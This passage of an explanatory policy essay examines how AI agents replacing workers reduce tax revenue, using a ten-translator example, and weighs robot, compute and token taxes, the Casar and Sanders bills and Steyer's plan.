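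An ordinary income tax doesn't need the second ledger, because it taxes the company's whole profit, whether people or machines produced it. The most useful entry in the passport would be the owner's name, which nobody could fill in for an ownerless agent.

### Better software and fewer inspectors

More reports help only if a tax authority can use them, and AI is making that easier. Johnson describes an IRS research program that uses machine learning to find underreported tax. Some authorities also use AI to track unpaid VAT faster.

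Tax authorities also receive more data to analyze. According to van der Woude in *Tax in the compute era*, an article sponsored by the tax software company Fonoa, around 100 million invoices a day go through the Indian government's portal. Electronic invoices would help catch agents that sell to businesses, because business customers usually need a valid invoice to deduct VAT. But agents that sell to consumers for stablecoins can sell without issuing invoices.

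The IRS shrank from about 103,000 employees in January 2025 to about 77,000 by that May, after the Trump administration offered resignation deals and cut jobs. About a quarter of its revenue agents, who carry out complex audits, left in those months. Britain, by contrast, plans to hire 5,500 more compliance staff by 2030.

Software can do some of this work, such as matching a million card reports to tax returns or tracing payments through thousands of wallets. It is less useful once the trail reaches a Bermuda company and a director who doesn't answer letters. Somebody then has to question the people involved, ask Bermuda for records and persuade a court to freeze an account. Such cases take an experienced auditor months, and the London deployer's tax bill of about $150,000 might be too small to justify assigning one.

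## The loss of taxes on wages when agents replace workers

The state can lose revenue when agents replace workers whose wages brought in more tax, even if deployers pay all the tax they owe. Economists who write about AI and public finance mostly worry about this loss, rather than about agents that hide their earnings.

### Ten translators and an agent

Suppose an American company sells $1,000,000 of translations a year and employs ten translators at $60,000 each, all single and with no other income. Under the 2026 federal rules, each salary brings in $9,180 of payroll tax, half of which the employer pays, and about $5,020 of income tax. The two taxes total $142,000 for all ten translators. The company spends $645,900 on wages and its half of the payroll tax. If it has no other costs, its profit is $354,100 and its corporate tax is about $74,400.

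The company then replaces all ten with the translation agent. Computing costs $400,000, so the profit rises to $600,000. The table compares three outcomes, and assumes for now that the translators never find other work. In the first, the company pays US corporate tax on the whole profit. In the second, it moves the profit to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and the United States taxes it at about 12.6 percent under its rules for foreign profits. In the third, rivals with their own agents force the company to cut its prices by a total of $245,900, which brings its profit back to the old level.

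| Federal tax per year | Ten translators | Agent, profit taxed at home | Agent, profit moved abroad | Agent, prices cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll tax | $91,800 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Income tax on wages | $50,200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax | $74,400 | $126,000 | $75,600 | $74,400 |
| Total | $216,400 | $126,000 | $75,600 | $74,400 |
| Change | | −$90,400 | −$140,800 | −$142,000 |

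Even when the profit stays in the country, the extra corporate tax replaces only $51,600 of the $142,000 in lost taxes, mainly because $400,000 of the money that used to pay translators now pays for computing. If all of that were the taxable profit of an American cloud company, it would bring in another $84,000, and the government would lose only $6,400 overall. The difference in tax rates matters less, since the translators' taxes came to about 22 percent of what they cost the company and the corporate rate is 21 percent.

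In practice, the cloud company spends much of the money on electricity and servers, many of which come from abroad. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026.

Taxes on shareholders could recover some of the loss. If the company paid its extra after-tax profit to a shareholder who owed the top rate on dividends, the government would get about $46,200 more. But most shares belong to owners who don't owe that rate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that American households and the nonprofits serving them directly owned 37 percent of corporate equity in 2018, down from 58 percent in 1981. They assume that the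 rest, held in funds and tax-favored accounts, bore no further tax.

Moving the profit abroad could also cost the United States more than the table shows. The 12.6 percent rate applies because an American company owns the subsidiary. If a foreign company's agent served the customers instead, the United States might collect nothing and lose the full $216,400.

When prices fall, the effect on revenue depends on who the customers are. A manufacturer that pays less for its manuals makes a larger profit, so the government may recover the missing $51,600 through the manufacturer's corporate tax. A private customer owes no federal tax on the savings. If the customer spends them, the money may become someone else's taxable wages, although that person could be in another country.

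### Whether the translators find other jobs

The table's harshest assumption is that all ten translators stop working for good. Acemoglu and colleagues report that most estimates of the permanent loss of earnings after losing a job are between 5 and 25 percent, and they use 15 percent. If all ten translators found jobs paying 15 percent less, or $51,000, they would bring in about $117,400 in taxes on wages, $24,600 less than before. With the profit taxed at home, the government would gain $51,600 in corporate tax. It would also gain slightly overall if seven found jobs at their old pay and the other three never worked again. If prices fell instead, the government would need all ten back at their old pay to avoid a loss.

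*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reviews what happened to people in earlier waves of job losses. A decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Employment generally recovered in places hit hard by Chinese imports in the 2000s, but almost entirely because new people entered those labor markets. That is bad for the people who lost their jobs, but a tax authority gets the same revenue whoever holds the job.

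Governments also spend more when people stop working. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate of $4,900 a year for each person out of work between 2010 and 2016. For ten translators, that would be another $49,000 a year.

Losing highly paid jobs would reduce revenue the most, because income tax rates rise with pay. An unmarried lawyer who earns $300,000 brings in about $100,000 of federal income and payroll tax, while five translators with the same combined pay bring in $71,000. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that AI could replace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be among the most affected.

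According to the brief, how much revenue the government loses depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies charge monopoly prices for AI. The brief is based on the RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, in which Price and Suresh (2026) simulated AI replacing all human labor and, separately, 10 percent of the workforce. They found federal revenue highly vulnerable. In the translators' case, a seller with a monopoly keeps a large profit that the state can tax, while a seller that charges only enough to cover its costs has no profit to tax.

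### How heavily wages and machines are taxed

Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax on labour in the United States at about 25.5 percent. Most of that is the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of close to 10 percent for everyone outside the top 5 percent of earners. Including the benefits that people lose when they take a job raises the figure to 33.5 percent. The effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts.

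About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from faster write-offs. Suppose a company buys $100,000 of servers. Traditionally, it would deduct the cost from its taxable profit over several years, as the servers wore out. With an immediate write-off, it deducts everything in the first year and saves $21,000 of tax at once. In effect, the government pays 21 percent of the price and later takes 21 percent of what the servers earn. The company therefore pays no corporate tax, on balance, on an investment that just breaks even. If it borrowed the money, it can also deduct the interest, so the government ends up subsidizing the investment.

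These write-offs were shrinking until July 2025, when President Trump signed a tax law that made the full write-off permanent. Under the old law, companies could immediately deduct 40 percent of the cost of equipment in 2025, and the share would have fallen to zero in 2027. The rates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). They show how much of the return on a new corporate investment goes to tax when the investment is only just worth making. A negative rate is a subsidy.

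| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

The tax system favors machines over workers because workers owe tax on their wages, while the return on a machine is almost untaxed. ITEP, a tax policy research group, instead illustrates the bias with a company that can deduct a $500,000 machine immediately but deducts $500,000 of wages over ten years. That comparison is misleading because the company also pays the wages over ten years, so in both cases it deducts the money when it spends it.

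Others reject the idea that the tax system encourages too much automation. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some machines, such as self-checkouts, displace workers while adding little to productivity. The Tax Foundation objects that this leaves out any useful work the cashiers do next. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputed the comparison of tax rates itself in its reply to a related MIT report (ITIF, 2020). On that point, the official figures support Acemoglu and colleagues. The Congressional Budget Office expects a rate of around 6 percent on new equipment over the coming decade, and the Congressional Research Service puts the rate at 3.3 percent.

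However, these very low rates apply only to the normal return. An immediate write-off does nothing to shelter rent, which bears the full 21 percent and then any tax on shareholders. Dynan and colleagues therefore build up a rate for AI income in three steps:

1. They assume that half of the income is a normal return on new investment and tax it at 10 percent.
2. They tax the other half, which comes from rent and existing assets, at 28 percent. This combines the corporate tax with a 9 percent effective tax on capital gains.
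3. The average is 19 percent, which they cut to 15 percent to allow for evasion.

For comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax. Most of the translation agent's $600,000 profit is rent, so if its owners paid tax in the United States, they might well pay a higher rate on it than the translators paid on their wages. The shortfall in tax appears when competition removes the rent and leaves only the normal return.

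### How much revenue comes from work

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes supply about 36 percent of revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent. Korinek and Lockwood attribute a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income and the rest to labour. Income tax on labour is therefore about 39 percent of revenue, which, added to payroll taxes, makes 75 percent.

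That remainder includes tax on retirement income, which doesn't stop when an agent takes someone's job, so Wenger's figure of about two thirds may be a better guide to the revenue at risk. Countries also differ in how much they rely on taxing wages. According to Transformer, income tax and national insurance contributions made up 42 percent of British government revenue in 2024–25.

### How far the labour share would have to fall

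The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, by the think tank ITIF, calculates how far this share would have to fall for federal revenue to be lower than the year before. The calculation starts from 2023, when the labour share was 57 percent and revenue was $4.7 trillion, about 17 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). It assumes that the economy grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024 and that wages are taxed at 17 percent.

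Revenue would rise to $4.9 trillion the next year if the labour share stayed the same. Each percentage-point fall in the labour share would then reduce revenue by 0.17 percent of GDP, or about $49 billion. ITIF finds that the share would have to drop to roughly 52 percent in a single year to cancel the increase. It would have to fall to about 21 percent to keep revenue below its starting level for ten years. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year.

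The result depends heavily on three assumptions. First, ITIF's growth rate must include inflation, because revenue that rises from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion grows by more than 4 percent, while real growth has been about 2 percent a year. Second, a 17 percent tax on wages implies that labour supplies only 57 percent of federal revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's figure of three quarters would require a rate of about 22 percent. These two assumptions make revenue look safer than it is. Third, ITIF counts no extra tax on the capital income that replaces the wages, which makes revenue look less safe than it is. The table corrects the assumptions one at a time.

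| Assumptions | Labour share at which revenue only matches the year before |
| --- | --- |
| ITIF's own | 52.7% |
| Real growth of 2 percent | 55.0% |
| Also a 22 percent tax on wages | 55.5% |
| Also a 15 percent tax on the new capital income | 52.2% |

The corrections almost cancel out, so ITIF's number is more reasonable than its method. A fall of about five points in one year would be extraordinary, and ITIF is probably right that AI won't make federal revenue shrink from one year to the next, as long as the economy keeps growing. But it would stop growing if sudden job losses caused a recession.

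Matching last year's revenue is also not enough, because a government's costs rise as the population ages and public employees' pay goes up. The loss is better measured against what the government would have collected if the labour share had stayed stable. If capital income is taxed at 15 percent and wages at 22 percent, each percentage point of GDP that moves from wages to capital income costs the government 0.07 percent of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, a five-point shift would cost $105 billion a year, which is a serious loss, but only about 2 percent of federal revenue.

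### The labour share and jobs in 2026

The American labour share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Roytburg. Corporate profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the same quarter. ITIF's threshold almost certainly uses a different measure of the labour share, so the 52.8 percent figure doesn't show that the country has reached it.

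Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the decline in the labour share largely predate AI and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending. The decline began long before AI agents existed. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the labour share in private businesses outside farming fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017.

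The evidence on jobs is no clearer. Korinek and Lockwood wrote in January 2026 that AI might be behind recent disappointing job figures, but that this was not yet certain. Since then, headline statistics such as the unemployment rate have shown no mass automation, but they could miss its early stages. Hiring was weak in 2026, and a company that gives new work to agents instead of hiring people doesn't lay anyone off. The government still loses the tax it would have collected on those people's salaries, but this loss is very hard to measure because the salaries were never paid.

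### What budget models project for the United States

The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. It projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years. Dynan and colleagues modeled what would happen if AI had a larger effect and Congress did not change taxes or spending rules.

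| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the official projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| 2 percent of workers lose out | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
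| 6 percent of workers lose out | 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

AI improves the budget in every scenario, even when millions of people lose their jobs. In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the two above it, but debt falls by no more because the extra income goes to capital and is taxed at 15 percent. If the richest fifth received that income as a mixture of wages and capital income, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. Gordon and Patel conclude in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing capital income more effectively would do more for the budget than a special tax on AI.

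There is reason to be cautious about these results. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points in the first scenario, while 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues warn that this saving may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let much of that spending keep pace with GDP.

Second, the last scenario applies the lower rate to the extra income from growth but doesn't count the tax lost when income from capital replaces the wages of displaced workers, which is the main loss in the translators' example. Dynan and colleagues suggest that this loss might be small if those workers were mostly low-paid. But the RAND researchers expect AI to hit highly paid workers hardest, in which case the loss could be large.

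Other American projections also show fiscal gains, but smaller ones once they allow for disruption. Economists at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, but caution that the gain may be smaller if growth favors capital over labor, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The think tank Third Way reports another Budget Lab estimate, in which AI reduces the deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP in a favorable case but by only 0.8 percent after allowing for labor market disruption. Bove's *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (2026) reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve found that disruption could cancel more than half of a possible $2.2 trillion saving by 2036.

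### A less favorable result for Europe

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion for the EU, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of value added, a measure close to GDP.

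Almost all of that increase comes from the shift in income from labour to capital. The revenue lost, as a share of value added, is the fall in the labour share multiplied by the difference between the tax rates on labour and capital. With hypothetical rates of 40 percent on labour and 20 percent on capital, a four-point fall would cost 0.8 percent of value added. The government could still balance its budget if public services grew more slowly than the economy. But the model assumes that people want more health care and education as they get richer, and that the government provides them.

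The deficit rises in the main scenario because of the assumption that people will want more public services. If the government kept services at their present level, the deficit would fall by 1.5 percent of value added. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without making the deficit worse, but in the main scenario people want 11.3 percent more. The main scenario also assumes that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices or wages, the saving would outweigh the loss.

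In this model, the deficit grows even though nobody becomes unemployed and wages rise, because wages rise more slowly than output. ITIF's main reassurance is that displaced workers will find new jobs, but in the model that would not be enough to prevent the deficit from growing. The effect varies between countries, mostly because the gap between taxes on labour and capital differs. Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit would grow over three times as much in Greece or Slovakia as in the Netherlands or Luxembourg.

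The result is worse if foreigners own the machines. Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit can then rise even if public services don't grow. Profit paid to owners abroad escapes the country's consumption taxes, and it also escapes the country's tax on capital if countries tax capital income where the owner lives. A European country could be in this position if its translators lost their jobs to an American company's agent. It would lose the tax on their wages, and the profit would belong to shareholders abroad.

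## Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens, and public shares in AI companies

If agents replace workers and governments lose the taxes on their wages, governments could tax the machines instead. Proposals made in 2026 would tax robots, computing power or the text that AI models process, or would give the public shares in AI companies. OpenAI could not easily avoid most of these measures, but an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on computers abroad could avoid nearly all of them.

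### From robots to tokens

A robot tax is a tax on owning or using machines that replace workers, or the removal of a tax break for such machines. The European Parliament's 2017 draft report suggested taxing robots' work, and said companies might also have to disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results. Parliament dropped the tax in February of that year. The same month, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that if a robot replaces a factory worker who earns $50,000, the government should tax the robot at a similar level. On that principle, the agent that replaced ten translators in the previous section would owe about $142,000 a year, the amount of payroll and income tax their jobs generated.

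Economists were mostly unimpressed by the idea of taxing robots. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that the tax would discourage investment and could reduce hiring, because some robots make workers more useful.

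South Korea came closest to trying a robot tax. Companies there could subtract from their tax bills 3 to 7 percent of what they spent on productivity-raising equipment, depending on the company's size. In 2017 the government proposed cutting this credit by up to two percentage points, and newspapers called the proposal the world's first robot tax. A company that lost the full two points would pay $20,000 more in tax for every $1 million it spent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites an evaluation of the Korean policy suggesting it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. That is mildly encouraging, but a small change to an equipment credit is weak evidence about taxing software rented by the hour.

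Gates renewed his call in August 2026 and extended it to AI tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words, and AI companies often charge business customers by the token. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, Gates argued that the tax system favors machines over workers. He wants a tax to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, without slowing uses such as making medicine cheaper. He said his critics overlook the wider value of work, and that a society with so much innovation can accept some inefficiency.

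### Should a tax fall on machines at all?

The standard argument against a robot tax comes from a 1971 result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, known as production efficiency. Under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things businesses use to make other things. Suppose a job costs $100 by hand and $90 by machine. A $15 tax on the machine makes the company do the job by hand, so the economy wastes $10 and the government collects nothing from the tax. A tax on the finished product raises money without changing which method is cheaper.

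The example assumes that the tax system treats the worker and the machine alike, but in the United States it doesn't. If the machine costs $105 and the worker costs $100 plus $15 of tax, the company buys the machine even though the worker is cheaper for society. A $15 tax on the machine would correct that, and so would removing the tax on the worker.

The 1971 result also assumes that the government can adjust its other taxes freely. In practice it cannot easily compensate the specific people whose wages fall because of robots, and several economists have calculated how large a robot tax this would justify. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT arrived at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. In a model by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, a tax makes sense while today's routine workers, who are too far into their careers to retrain, are still in the labor force, but the best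 rate is zero once they retire.

If Costinot and Werning's range applied to the $500,000 the deployer spent building the translation agent, the tax would be between $5,000 and $18,500, far less than the $142,000 a year in lost taxes on wages. Such a tax is meant to protect some workers' pay and should not be expected to replace the lost revenue.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a related argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. A tax on labor-displacing technology could steer inventors toward tools that make workers more productive. But this stops working once labor has lost most of its value, because no tool can then raise wages much.

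### Tax the sale, not the machine

Korinek and Lockwood ask what a government should do when wages are a small part of the economy but humans still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages can't be the main source of money in that period. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, restate their formula for the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

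Here, s is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly taxable wages shrink as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent, and 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent. Even 9.5 percent is far below what rich countries collect now, and no government would want to tax at the ceiling.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a consumption tax of 25 percent, someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods, just as if the government had taken 20 percent of the $100. This holds whether the $100 came from a salary or from selling AI shares, so the tax reaches the owners of AI when they spend. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because the rate stays the same from year to year.

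A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn than from people who save. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an equal cash payment to everyone offsets this and makes the system as a whole progressive. Korinek and Lockwood also expect practical limits, because people may evade the tax or cook and clean for themselves instead of buying taxed services. If those limits are tight and inequality is high, they would accept some tax on the normal return to capital. They would tax economic rent heavily wherever the tax authority can identify it.

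They conclude from this that a tax on AI should fall on the AI services consumers buy, not on the machines and services businesses use in production.

| Tax | What it falls on | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot tax | A machine used in production | Mostly fails |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware or power | Mostly fails |
| Tax on robot services | Home cleaning, for example | Passes |
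| Token tax | Text a model processes | Passes for private use only |
| Digital services tax | Revenue from online services | Passes for private use only |

Existing digital services taxes work poorly. Britain's falls largely on advertising and marketplace fees, which businesses pay, so it raises the cost of production much as a robot tax does. A compute tax on data center owners also fails, but Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing the monopoly profits of hardware producers, such as chip makers, is efficient.

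### A token tax on the translation agent

Irwin and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, propose a token tax that follows this test. The tax is a percentage of what the AI company charges the customer, so a 10 percent rate adds 10 cents of tax to $1 of tokens. The revenue goes to the country where the customer is, wherever the model runs. Business use and AI companies below a revenue threshold are exempt.

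Suppose the translation agent's deployer spends the whole $400,000 on tokens from an AI company. Under this proposal, the deployer owes no tax on the tokens because it is a business. The private customers who buy the translations owe nothing either, because they aren't buying tokens. If businesses had to pay the tax, a 10 percent rate would come to $40,000, or 6.7 percent of the deployer's $600,000 profit.

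The exemption makes economic sense, but it leaves most of the cases people worry about untaxed, since businesses are the ones replacing workers with agents. The token tax would then fall mainly on personal chatbots. In a country with VAT, subscribers to a foreign chatbot should already be paying VAT on it, so the token tax would work like a higher rate of VAT for AI. VAT already covers the translations themselves.

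A government could drop the exemption and use the tax to replace lost revenue. To recover the full $142,000 in taxes on the translators' wages, it would need a rate of 35.5 percent on the $400,000 bill. If token prices then fell by half, the same rate would recover only $71,000.

### The Casar bill

The most detailed token tax before the US Congress is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced it on August 6, 2026. Large AI companies would owe a percentage of the value of their tokens or a percentage of their AI revenue, whichever amount is greater. The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue, and rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

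For a company that sells all its tokens at market value, the revenue calculation always gives the higher amount. On the translation agent's $400,000 bill, the AI company would owe $12,000 rather than $8,000, and would probably try to pass the tax on to its customer. The token calculation matters when a company gives AI away. A company whose chatbot processed $1 billion worth of tokens but earned only $300 million would owe $20 million under the token calculation, instead of $9 million under the revenue calculation.

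According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, all the tax revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and housing. At the starting rate, every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion in tax, enough to pay for about 46,000 jobs at the translators' old salary, not counting the cost of benefits and administration. That $3 billion is under 0.2 percent of the $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes that the Congressional Budget Office expects for 2026, a figure quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

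Linking the tax rate to unemployment makes the tax a kind of insurance. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in the press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax will raise little money if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong. But the trigger is crude, because an ordinary recession would also raise the bill's measure of unemployment, a broad rate that includes people who have given up looking for work. If AI held down wages without putting people out of work, the tax rate would stay at its minimum while wages brought in less tax revenue.

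The bill addresses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by taxing the company that deploys such a model if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. An American publisher that replaced its translators with one would clearly meet this condition. A new company in Bermuda that never employed translators would not, because it has no workforce costs to reduce, and neither would an ownerless agent, because it isn't a company.

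### A fraction of a cent in California

Tom Steyer, a billionaire and climate campaigner, proposed a token tax while running for governor of California in 2026. He would have asked voters to approve a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data that large AI companies process, according to his campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*. The money would have gone into a state investment fund for infrastructure, housing, education and other public services. Gizmodo traces the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who raised it in 2025.

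The plan gives no rate, and the choice of fraction makes a large difference. If tokens cost $10 per million, the translation agent's $400,000 buys 40 billion tokens.

| Tax per token | Tax on 40 billion tokens |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth of a cent | $40,000,000 |
| A thousandth of a cent | $400,000 |
| A millionth of a cent | $400 |

A fixed tax per token, unlike a percentage of the price, doesn't bring in less revenue when prices fall. But each time AI gets cheaper, the tax becomes a larger share of what buyers pay, and it would eventually be most of it.

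Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Tax that the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, Bloomberg Government reported. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax consumers' use and exempt companies'. They want to raise money with as little waste as possible, whereas Steyer wanted corporations to pay for the disruption they cause, and a voter could reasonably prefer his aim. Steyer's tax would lead companies to use less AI even where it is the better tool. They could also move the processing out of California unless the law taxed it by the customer's location. The tax would not apply to an agent running on an open model abroad, because no large AI company processes its data.

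### Shares instead of cash

Under Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million more, so an investor who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. If the company later issued shares to its employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

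The bill applies to any company with over $200 million a year from AI data centers, chips for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. News reports describe it much more narrowly, as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Companies that also do other business would have to separate the AI part, and only that part would owe the tax.

The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote the shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments and public services. The fund could not sell shares to raise the money.

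CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports Sanders's estimate that the first payments would be about $1,000 a person each year. For 340 million people, that is $340 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would have to be worth $6.8 trillion, and the companies, half of which it would own, $13.6 trillion. The companies would have to pay $680 billion a year in dividends, because private shareholders would get as much per share as the fund. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit. The dividends would therefore have to come mainly from chip makers and cloud companies, and $1,000 looks optimistic for the early years.

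Shares have an advantage over a profits tax. A company can lower its tax bill by booking its profit in Bermuda, but an owner of half the parent company still owns half of that profit. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, also favors a tax paid in stock and argues that the corporate tax already fails with large multinationals.

Investors would expect it to happen again. Korinek and Lockwood show that a surprise tax on existing wealth does less damage in theory than a continuing tax on the return to capital, but they consider it impractical because people fear further expropriation. Someone deciding whether to finance the next AI company would consider the chance of losing half of it. The bill would also let the fund's directors put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. That may be desirable, but it would tend to lower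 the public's dividends.

A government can avoid the expropriation problem by buying shares with ordinary tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood like public stakes as insurance because the shares pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI transforms the economy and taxes on wages collapse. They also mention two private versions. Under windfall clauses, AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Universal Basic Capital would give every citizen shares of their own. Public ownership has support beyond Sanders. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called in June for the federal government to own a stake in AI companies (Fortune, 2026), and the Sanders bill quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in support of public funds.

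The payments would vary from year to year. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The fund would own no part of the translation agent's company, which is far below $200 million. But it would own half of the AI company that sells the agent its tokens. If that company made a 25 percent profit on the $400,000 bill, the fund's half would be $50,000. The fund would lose that $50,000 if the deployer switched to an open model and ran it on her own computers.

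### The same agent on an open model abroad

The table compares the taxes on the translation agent when it buys tokens from a large American AI company and when a Bermuda company runs an open model on its own computers in Finland. The VAT row assumes private customers in countries that charge 20 percent.

| Tax | Tokens from an AI company | Open model abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent token tax, no exemption | $40,000 | $0 |
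| 10 percent token tax, business exempt | $0 | $0 |
| Casar bill, starting rate | $12,000 | Probably $0 |
| Sanders share levy on the deployer | $0 | $0 |
| VAT on the translations | $200,000 | $200,000, if the seller registers |

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that self-hosted models are an unsolved problem. They suggest an international register of advanced AI chips, and perhaps hardware that reports how its owner uses it. Either would need the cooperation of the countries that gain by hosting untaxed computers. A token tax would also give deployers a reason to leave the AI companies that tax authorities can find. This deployer would save $40,000 a year by leaving.

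### Objections and replies

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks how anyone would identify one robot or one token. He is right that robots are hard to define. An industrial arm is a robot, but it is debatable whether a self-checkout or a thermostat that learns is one. Tokens can be counted, but the count varies by model, and the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids most of these problems, because the tax authority can use the amount on the invoice.

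An AI company could still lie about its number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks. The cloud company would compare reported tokens with its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, a method they borrow from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. They concede that the first two checks don't work reliably yet, so for now the tax would need the third, which is the most intrusive. In many cases an ordinary audit of the company's sales would probably be enough.

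They also compare their tax with one on the number of calculations a computer performs. They argue that if a developer makes its model twice as efficient, a tax on calculations falls by half for the same work, while a token tax stays the same. That is true of a tax of a fixed amount per token, but their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the developer passed the savings on to customers.

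In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ostertag (2026) argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, burden small firms most and drive data centers to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Relocation is a serious objection to a tax on hardware, but a much weaker one to a tax based on where the customer lives, because moving the data center would not change the tax owed.

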